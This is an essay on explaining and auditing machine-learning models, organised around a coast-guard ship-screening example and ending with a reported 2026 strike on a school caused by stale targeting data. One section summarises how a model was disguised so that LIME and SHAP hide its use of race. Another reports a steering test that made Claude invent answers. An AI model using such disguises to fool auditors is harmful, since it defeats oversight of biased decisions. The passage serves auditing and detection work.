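The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual the program proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam scores and their race. They then asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. When every unit of difference counted the same, the program proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the weighted distance, it left grades unchanged and produced sentences such as "If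 your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For both Black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual included being white, which shows that race affected the model's predictions.

Even the ship that scores 80 has three counterfactuals at a cut-off of 50: its transponder is on, its owner is not flagged, or both. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, which can lead to different counterfactuals. They suggest showing people a varied selection, since the closest one may not be useful to them.

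They deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also had a good reason to treat the inputs as independent, because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data. For example, if an officer checking records finds that a clerk mistyped the owner's name, correcting it doesn't switch on the transponder.

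Assuming that inputs are independent is a mistake when people will act on the counterfactual, because changing one input can change another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a bank that lends if salary plus five times savings comes to $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If salary and savings are treated as independent, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30 percent of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, which brings the total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). The applicant then needs a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 given by the counterfactual.

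In their other example, a farming team learns that its rice would yield more at a higher altitude and moves the paddy uphill. But the temperature drops by about one degree for every 100 meters of altitude, so the predicted yield may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the inputs listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those inputs don't affect any of the others.

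The researchers propose searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, counting the changes that follow from each action. On a German credit dataset, the older method told a 32-year-old man to wait six years, while theirs told him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older advice took 39 percent more effort on average with one kind of model and 65 percent more with another. The researchers defined the measure of effort themselves and estimated how the inputs affect each other by fitting straight lines to the same data, so these figures show that the difference can be large, but not how large it would be at a real bank. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that later work proved no method can guarantee such advice will work without the full causal model, although a diagram of what influences what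 is enough for advice that will probably work.

Following advice may change the model's output without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. The loan applicant could borrow $5,000 from relatives to reach the threshold and get the loan without being any more able to repay it.

### Experiments inside a neural network

Researchers can also intervene on the steps between input and output. The ship tool has one such step, the product GF, which is 1 when a ship shows both signs. If they set GF to 0 for the ship that scores 80 but leave both inputs at 1, the score falls to 10 + 20 + 10 = 40. This cancels the advice, which shows that the advice depends on the combination of the two signs.

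In a neural network the intermediate steps are *activations*, the numbers that its units pass on as it processes an input. Researchers either knock out an activation by setting it to zero or an average, which they call ablation, or replace it with the value it took on a different input, which they call activation patching. *Locate, Steer, and Improve (2026)* gives the effect of replacing an activation o with õ as

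ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

which is Pearl's notation applied inside the machine. To patch the ship tool, one would copy GF = 1 from the ship that scores 80 into a silent ship with an unflagged owner. The score rises from 30 to 70. No real ship can score 70, which illustrates a general difficulty: the intervention can put a network into a state that no input would ever produce.

Patching every component of a large model takes a separate run for each one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, researchers usually estimate all the effects from gradients and then run exact patches only on the most promising components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) diagnoses errors in these estimates and proposes a correction.

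By 2026 these methods had become standard in research on language models. Earlier studies had used them to find where GPT models store facts, and which parts of GPT-2 Small work out who receives something in a sentence. Inc. Russia reports a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on its model Claude. By default, Claude declines to answer when it lacks information, and an internal signal for "known information" turns this default off. When the researchers switched the signal on for something unknown, Claude made up an answer. The signal therefore helps control whether Claude answers, which a correlation between the two would not have been enough to show.

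Researchers disagree about how much a patch proves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the results as definitive causal claims. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts (2026)* cites a more cautious view, that a patch is evidence of a contribution under one particular setup and doesn't explain the whole algorithm. The caution seems right, since *Weight Patching (2026)* notes that results depend on how researchers alter the input and which output they measure, and that an activation can affect the output even if the ability isn't located in that component. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, just as removing one sign changes nothing at a cut-off of 15. *Every Ablation Is a Dose (2026)* examines a related case, in which a network seems to repair itself after researchers remove a part.

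It also helps to know what the parts represent before testing them. Around 2024, maps of a network's internal concepts looked worse the more closely people examined them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature labeled "God" responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text. More recently, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, far more than the 2022 work on neurons that mix unrelated concepts had suggested. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but doubts it means anyone will soon solve interpretability. A label for a neuron still doesn't show that the neuron affects a given output. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits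 Updates* reported an early finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether turning the feature up will change the model's behavior.

All of this requires access to the network's internals and a lot of time, so it is work for developers. An officer with a suspicious radar report can do a cruder experiment on the image. If the network may have responded to the vessel's wake, the officer can paint over the wake with open sea and run the image again. If the report disappears, the wake probably mattered, although the painted patch may look like nothing in the training images, and the network may have reacted to that instead. To check, the officer can paint over an equally large stretch of empty water. If the report disappears then too, the experiment doesn't show whether the wake mattered.

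## Check the explanation against the model

Reruns can also test an explanation program before any officer relies on it. Suppose a company offers the coast guard a program that draws bars or heat maps to explain a learned model's outputs. People can't tell by looking whether such pictures accurately show how the model reached its outputs, so officers' opinions of them won't help the coast guard decide whether to accept the program. The tester can run four checks, and should write down the pass marks before seeing any results.

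### Plant an input and look for it

The tester should start with a model whose correct explanation is known, and the easiest is one written by hand. For the ship that scores 80, with a ship showing neither sign as the baseline, a Shapley program should return 40 points for the silent transponder and 30 for the flag. If it doesn't, it has a bug or the wrong settings. A program that passes this test may still fail on a large network, so the tester should also try it on a model similar to the real one, built so that the correct explanation is known.

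For an image model, developers can put a small white square in the corner of every training photograph of a fishing boat and train a copy of the network on the altered set. The tester then deletes the square from new photographs. If the copy stops labeling them "fishing boat", the square drives its output, and a heat map that leaves the corner dark is wrong. If the copy still recognizes the boats, it may never have used the square, and a dark corner could be right.

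*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test of this type on features from inside a neural network. The researchers made 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one known edit, then checked whether each method ranked the edited features above random others. SHAP had an AUC of 0.792 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.520, hardly better than guessing, when it removed something. The answer key was imperfect, since the output moved in the expected direction for only 70 to 77 percent of the pairs. Still, a coast guard should test explanations on removed signals as well as added ones, because its main warning sign is a signal that stops.

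A program that passes can find one strong input in this type of model, but it may miss weak inputs, or inputs that matter only in combination. If it fails, it is no use for catching problems like the word "portable" on the X-rays.

### Scramble the model

If a tester replaces a network's trained parameters with random numbers, the network can no longer distinguish a bird from a bus, so an explanation of its output should change.

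Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several kinds of heat map on a network trained on photographs. They randomized the network layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew each map after every step. They compared the new maps with the originals by eye and by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every layer was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

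With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible after many of the model's layers had been randomized, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The outline stayed because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph itself remains visible in the map. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in the pattern.

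In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. The methods that failed drew maps much like those of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

The coast guard can run the same test on a formula. If the tester changes the ship tool's values from 20, 10 and 40 to 5, 60 and 0, the bars should change from 40 and 30 to 5 and 60. The text generator would probably still print "unusual route for this cargo".

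A pass is weak evidence, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow. A program that turned the parameters into meaningless bars would also pass. Developers can also adjust a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies a method that multiplies gradients by the input, so that the outline of a digit no longer survives the shuffled labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result depends on how the tester randomizes the parameters. The result also depends on the measure of similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which uses the check on a newer type of image model, reports more similarity under one common measure than under another.

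A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. If the picture stays the same whatever the model has learned, it can't show what the model has learned.

### Remove the inputs ranked highest

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing the same number of inputs chosen at random. Researchers use several versions of this check. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the top inputs, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and should be small. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output changes predicted from the explanation's scores and the actual changes.

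These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree when either of two inputs is enough to produce the advice, like the ship tool's signs at a cut-off of 15. The silence scores well on sufficiency because it produces the advice on its own, but badly on comprehensiveness because removing it doesn't change the advice.

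The same measure can give opposite results depending on which removals the tester tries. The table compares the Shapley bars for the ship that scores 80 with the bars that LIME approaches when it counts only the closest variants.

| Sign removed | Actual drop | Drop the Shapley bars predict | Drop the LIME bars predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| silence | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| flag | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| both | 70 | 70 | 110 |

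If the tester removes one sign at a time, the LIME bars are exactly right and the Shapley bars are off by 20 points each time. With all three removals, the Shapley bars have the lower average squared error, about 267 against 533 for LIME's. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tester must justify such choices by the explanation's purpose. An officer mostly worries that one record is wrong, which favors removing one at a time. The researchers applied their approach to a US bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons that lenders must give when they refuse credit. The setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

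The output may also drop only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, as with the painted-over wake. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain changes within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on such changes. Developers can instead retrain the model without the removed inputs, but then they are testing a different model from the one the officer uses.

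Some tests favor particular explanation methods. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), a removal test may work so much like the explanation method that it mainly measures how similar the two are. For example, Kernel SHAP has an advantage if it and the test both fill gaps with values from the same 100 background ships. Sarpong and Commey point out that checking whether the bars add up to the right total is pointless for methods that guarantee they will.

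Recent benchmarks suggest that no single measure can establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, two of the faithfulness measures showed no correlation with the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes measuring how well a simple predictor built from the explanations reproduces the model's outputs. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, this measure's rankings of four explanation methods had average correlations of only 0.45 and 0.43 with the rankings from two established measures.

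If removing the top three inputs has no more effect than removing three at random, and the model handles missing inputs normally, the tester should reject the program. A pass shows that the top inputs matter together for the cases tested, but not that each bar is the right length.

### Change the settings and compare methods

The tester should then run the program again on the same ships with a new random seed, more samples and a different set of background ships. If the longest bar moves from one record to another when only the seed changes, the program needs more samples. The bars should move when the background ships change.

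Comparisons between explanation methods are harder to interpret. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top inputs, ranked the inputs differently or gave the same input opposite signs. Nearly all thought the methods' raw numbers were not comparable.

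Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods on two tables of personal records, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

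In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. They judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of cases. When they chose one explanation over the other, about a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. A further 23 percent were that LIME and SHAP are for tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors the more convincing explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. The paper's headline figure is that 86 percent use arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know what to do when explanations disagree. It comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two used some measure of faithfulness.

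When two methods disagree, it is better to give both the same baseline, rerun the model, and see which method's bars predicted the change in output. Taking a vote among methods would be a mistake, since several share the same assumptions. Agreement doesn't prove the methods are right, since developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes.

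Some disagreement will remain however good the methods are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. In the example of the watch list that always matches the database, a faithful ranking puts the database first if the model uses the flag and the watch list first if the model uses the list. The ranking can therefore change when the developers retrain the model. It can stay the same only if it is wrong about one version of the model or leaves the two inputs unranked.

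### A model built to look harmless

All of these checks assume that the developers are not trying to fool the tester. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how they could. The researchers started with a model that labeled defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. LIME correctly identified race as the only input that mattered. They then built a disguised version that made the same decisions about real defendants, but LIME ranked a harmless, irrelevant input first in every case they tested. In one example, LIME's weight for race went from -0.42 to 0.

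A similar disguise aimed at SHAP kept race from ranking as the most important input for 84 percent of defendants, and its decisions matched those of the undisguised racist model in 91 percent of cases. A version that used two irrelevant inputs to hide the influence of race succeeded for only 67 percent. Disguises designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP, so running both methods might have exposed them.

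An easier way to catch such a model is to count its outputs by race on real cases, because it labels nearly every African American defendant high-risk and nearly everyone else low-risk. A coast guard that buys the model and the explanations from the same company should make such counts itself, for instance by the owner's nationality, using the version of the model that officers will use.

### Two models with the same bar

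A program can pass every check and still leave an operator unable to answer a simple question, such as whether the score would go up or down if one reading rose a little. Take two models with a single input x:

| x | Model A: x | Model B: 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Models A and B both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With 0 as the baseline, any method whose bars add up to the difference in output must give x a bar of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of A is 1 and the slope of B is 3 − 4x = −1. Although the bar is the same, someone with a reading of 1 would lower the score by reducing x under model A and by increasing it under model B.

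Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The bars add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline.
- If the model is a sum of separate curves, each input gets the bar that its own curve would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both this condition and the one above.
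- The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behavior near the case with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Under these conditions, using the bars to distinguish between any two behaviors near the case, such as rising and falling, is not reliably better than guessing. If a rule based on the bars flags every falling model at least 80 percent of the time, it will also wrongly flag some rising models about 80 percent of the time or more. For any behavior near the case and any number, the proof constructs a model that has that behavior and gets that number as its bar. This is possible because the model's curve can bend between the case and the baseline to make up the difference.

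The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the bars mislead for the coast guard's own model. Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the problem is common. In a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a random value for a, the bar has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the bars to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing on images. The image result matters less for heat maps, because the researchers tested single pixels and people look at regions.

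The theorem does not apply to linear models, where the bars show the effect of each input correctly. It also does not apply to yes-or-no inputs like the ship tool's, although the researchers expect similar results for inputs with more than a few possible values. The bars can still mislead when inputs are yes-or-no, as the fever and cough example showed.

### When the deciding input gets zero

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have a different complaint about Shapley values. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

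| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, input 1 is 1, which makes the output 1 whatever input 2 is. If the four cases are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Input 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 when counted first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when counted second. These effects cancel, so its bar is 0. Input 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 when counted first and has no effect when counted second, so its bar is the average, 0.25, although changing it alone would not change the output.

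Some defenders of Shapley values rely on their uniqueness, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out to prove rigorously. Others say that SHAP has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defense and reply that popularity doesn't establish rigor. Another defense is that the numbers only need the right interpretation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this because its authors can't think of an interpretation that wouldn't mislead people.

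That goes too far. The bars in the example correctly divide up the 0.25-point difference between this case and the average case, which is all they are defined to do. But operators naturally take a bar of zero to mean that they can ignore the input, and here that would be a serious mistake. The dispute is still open. The NeurIPS machine learning conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and the paper recommends reading the public reviews.

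The critics would keep Shapley's averaging but change the quantity being averaged. They would score a set of inputs 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't, so in the example input 1 gets 1 and input 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared this version with SHAP on eleven datasets and report essentially no correlation between the rankings, but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about flowers, on a scale where 1 means identical top inputs.

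Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how much any explanation of a single output narrows down what the model might be. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit it are, as a group, less complex than the models that fit the output alone. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative about smooth functions in general. These methods become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple in some way, for example that its trees are shallow or that its output can't change faster than a certain rate. Developers could therefore state such limits, or show that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy Article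 86 of the AI Act without such additions.

An explanation can fail their strict standard and still be useful. For example, "Without the flag this ship would score 30" rules out few of the possible models, but it is true and it is what the officer needs to know.

### When to rerun the model

Bars are enough for some of an operator's questions, and the others need new runs.

| Question | Can the bars settle it? | What to run |
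|---|---|---|
| How does the gap between this ship and the average ship divide among the inputs? | yes, under the stated rule | nothing more |
| Which records should the officer check first? | they suggest an order | the same ship without each record in turn |
| What would the ship score if the flag were wrong? | no | one case |
| Would a slightly higher reading raise the score? | only if the model is linear | a few values just above and below |
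| Does the model use the owner's nationality? | no, a zero bar doesn't rule it out | many real ships, with the nationality changed |
| Does it flag owners of one nationality more often? | no | no new runs, a count of its outputs on real ships |

The number of runs needed depends on how precise the question is. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many it takes to find out whether changing an input by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent, if the output never changes faster than the inputs. For one input, their formula gives a 92 percent chance of detecting this with five random trials. For ten inputs that may matter only in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs. At a hundredth of a second each, these would take more than three of the officer's five minutes, so the developers should run such searches before the tool goes into use and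 leave the single reruns to the officer.

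## Show where the data came from, how much it weighed and how old it is

Rerunning the ship tool without the owner's flag shows that the flag adds 50 points for the ship that scores 80, but an officer has to check the underlying data to find out whether the flag is correct.

A tool can learn from data in advance or look it up for each case. If the coast guard replaced the formula with a model trained on past boardings, those boardings would affect every score, including the scores of ships built years later. The transponder record and the ownership database are live sources, which the tool reads again for each ship, but the score ignores the age of each record. An officer can phone the registry to confirm an old flag or get a false one deleted. If clerks mislabeled a batch of past boardings, only the developers can fix the problem, by correcting the labels and retraining the model.

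### Trace an output to past cases

The influence of a training case on an output is how much that output would change if the developers had trained the model without the case. For example, a very simple model might estimate a ship's chance of carrying contraband from the share of past ships with the same signs that carried it. If officers found contraband on eight of ten past ships that showed both signs, the model gives the next such ship an 80 percent chance. Without one of the eight, the figure would be 7 out of 9, or 77.8 percent, a drop of 2.2 percentage points. Without one of the two ships that had no contraband, it would be 8 out of 9, or 88.9 percent, a rise of 8.9 points. A screen that listed the most influential past cases would therefore put two ships without contraband at the top, under advice to inspect, and an officer would probably mistake that for a fault.

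Measuring influence this way takes one training run per case. With 10,000 past boardings and a model that trains in a minute, that is a week of computing. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model:

change in output without case i ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here n is the number of training cases, and gᵢ measures how the model's error on case i would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. The vector g measures how the output being explained would respond to the same changes, and the matrix H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained values. The ten-ship model has one parameter, the 0.8. With half the squared difference as the error, g and H are both 1, and gᵢ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for a ship with contraband. The formula predicts that removing such a ship lowers the output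 by 2.0 points, against a true drop of 2.2. For an empty ship it predicts a rise of 8.0, against a true rise of 8.9. The estimates are too small because the formula treats removing a case as a very small change, but one case in ten is a large share of the data.

The matrix H is the hardest part to compute and store because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, needs a trillion entries, or about four terabytes. Researchers therefore approximate H or avoid it. TracIn, a Google method from 2020, avoids H by saving copies of the model at different stages of training and adding up how far each step on case i would have moved the output. In 2023 Anthropic researchers estimated influence in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Comparing an output with every training text still took too much computation, so they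 screened the texts first and scored only some of them.

To check such estimates, researchers retrain the model without some of the data and compare the predicted change with the actual one. The estimates match retraining well for logistic regression, where training always ends at the same solution. Training a neural network can end at a different solution each time, and changing only the random seed may change an output more than removing one case does. In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom wrote that the estimates for large networks often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method, MAGIC, comes close to the true effect, but it requires calculating derivatives back through the entire training run. Even a perfect estimate for single cases can mislead, because removing either of two nearly identical boardings may change almost nothing if the model learned the same thing from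 both.

Influence estimates are mainly a tool for developers, who can use them to find mislabeled boardings among thousands. A panel of similar past ships takes less computation and is probably more useful to an officer, as long as nobody presents it as the source of the score. The panel shows what happened to those ships, whether or not the model learned anything from them.

An officer may learn more from a page of plain text about the training data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed such a document, the datasheet, in 2018. It answers standard questions about why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they cleaned and labeled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. In a datasheet for the coast guard's boardings, the most useful line might be "Officers boarded these ships because the old tool picked them." Another might be "None of these boardings took place in winter,"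 which an officer on duty in January could act on. The EU's AI Act requires providers to keep similar information, including where training data came from, in technical documentation for regulators, but this requirement doesn't extend to showing it to the officer.

### One tip behind two reports

Live sources need a different kind of record, because the weight an officer should give a report depends on where the other reports came from.

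Suppose 1 percent of the ships in a strait carry contraband, and an informant names one ship. In the past the informant has named 40 percent of the ships with contraband and 2 percent of those without. A ship with contraband is therefore 20 times as likely to be named as one without, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 20. The port authority also names the ship. It has named 30 percent of ships with contraband and 3 percent of those without, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

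If the two work independently, the officer multiplies the odds by both ratios. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 1/99 × 20 × 10, or about 2.02, which is a probability of 67 percent. Counting ships gives the same answer. Of 10,000 ships, 100 carry contraband, and the informant names 40 of those and 198 of the rest. The port authority also names 12 of the 40 and about 6 of the 198. So both name about 18 ships, and 12 of them, or 67 percent, carry contraband.

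But the port authority may just have written down what the informant told it. Every ship with the informant's report then has both reports, and the probability of contraband is 40 out of 238, or 17 percent. An officer who took the reports as independent would expect to find contraband on two boardings out of three, but would find it on one in six. In an intermediate case, the port authority looks into each tip and passes on 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. Its report then doubles the odds given by the tip alone, and the probability is 29 percent.

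Readers can't tell from the two reports alone which case applies, so somebody has to record it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording provenance, the history of where a piece of data came from. It describes things (such as a flag in the database), the activities that produced them and the people or organizations responsible. It can also record that one thing "was derived from" another. If links from the flag and the port authority's report both lead back to the same tip, a program can find the common origin and count the tip once. But two reports can share an origin that nobody recorded, so software that finds no common origin should display "independence unknown" unless somebody has checked.

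### When two assessments agree

The same problem arises inside a single system that combines several kinds of data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues note that networks trained on several kinds of input often rely on whichever is easiest to learn, and that high accuracy doesn't show which kind a prediction was based on. Developers can find out by adding up the attributions of all the inputs of one kind, or by rerunning the model without them. They could also have the system judge each kind of data separately and show the operator each judgment. An officer could then see when the radar image and the ownership papers disagreed.

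Mishra and colleagues tested that display in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan they had preregistered. They recruited 240 German-speaking adults who had experience with used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high in 16 listings from the website mobile.de. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Half of those who saw the separate assessments, and half of those who did not, also got short written explanations.

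The researchers picked the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time, both when the separate assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

| Separate assessments | What participants did | Saw only the overall advice | Also saw the separate assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed | accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
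| agreed | overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| conflicted | accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| conflicted | overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who could see the two assessments agree accepted the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. The researchers had predicted that the display would help most when the assessments conflicted.

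The display raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points overall, but chance could produce a difference that large in a study of this size. Any gain would have come from following a system that was right more often than its users. Participants who saw everything, including explanations, were right 66.9 percent of the time, and those who saw only the overall advice were right 61.8 percent of the time. Accepting every piece of advice would have been right 75 percent of the time. If a system were less accurate than its users, the same push toward agreement would do harm. The written explanations also increased acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but had no measurable effect on how often people caught errors.

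The researchers suggest that participants may have read agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from one model and could share the same errors. They can't establish this, because they didn't vary how independent the assessments were. The study has other limits that matter for anyone designing a screen for professionals. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't find out how useful a conflict was as a sign of error. Only eight of the listings in each group had wrong advice. In real systems, conflict often does go with errors, but the study deliberately removed that link.

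### How long a record stays true

Suppose that 7 percent of the ownership records go out of date each year. A record confirmed a year ago still holds with probability 93 percent, and one confirmed t years ago with probability 0.93ᵗ:

| Years since anyone confirmed the record | Chance that it still holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 48% |

After ten years the record is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The coast guard can estimate the yearly rate at which records become wrong by rechecking 200 that were confirmed a year earlier. If 14 are wrong, the best estimate is 7 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. A ten-year-old record would then have roughly a 30 to 65 percent chance of still being correct.

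The table also assumes that every record is equally likely to change. If half the owners never change and the records of the other half go out of date at 14 percent a year, 7 percent of all records still go out of date in the first year, but 61 percent remain correct after ten years. So it is worth estimating separate rates for, say, state shipping lines and one-ship companies.

For a silent ship with a ten-year-old flag, the tool could show "80 if the flag still holds, 30 if not, and the flag is ten years old." This takes longer to read than a single score, but the officer can see what to check. Using the figures above to reduce the score as the flag ages would instead give a weighted average of 54. The tool would still advise inspection, but based on a score that fits neither case.

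If the screen puts an age warning on every flag that nobody has confirmed for twelve months, the rate above implies that 93 of every 100 flags newly given the warning are still correct. An officer who phones the registry about all of them will hear "no change" nearly every time, and may stop phoning.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died. The newspaper reports two missiles, while other accounts report three.

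The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The American targeting database still listed the building as military. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the region, set the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

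An intelligence analyst remarked on the change in 2019, people familiar with the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The analyst typed the remark into a digital tool that had no link to the targeting database, and it never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The organization had the correct information for almost seven years, but anyone who looked up the record in the database would have found no trace of it.

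The record's age triggered a warning, if CNN's sources are right. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that messages in the targeting system marked information on some Iranian targets as years old and in need of checking. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the CNN report, adds that a senior officer had to approve such a site before it could go on the target list. Two of the sources said that commanders gave that approval for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

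Analysts rushed to update thousands of records before the war but did not finish. Aydogan (2026) writes in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that they updated records on mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for protecting American forces but not civilians, since a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, and much of the data on the first targets was more than ten years old. The White House neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account.

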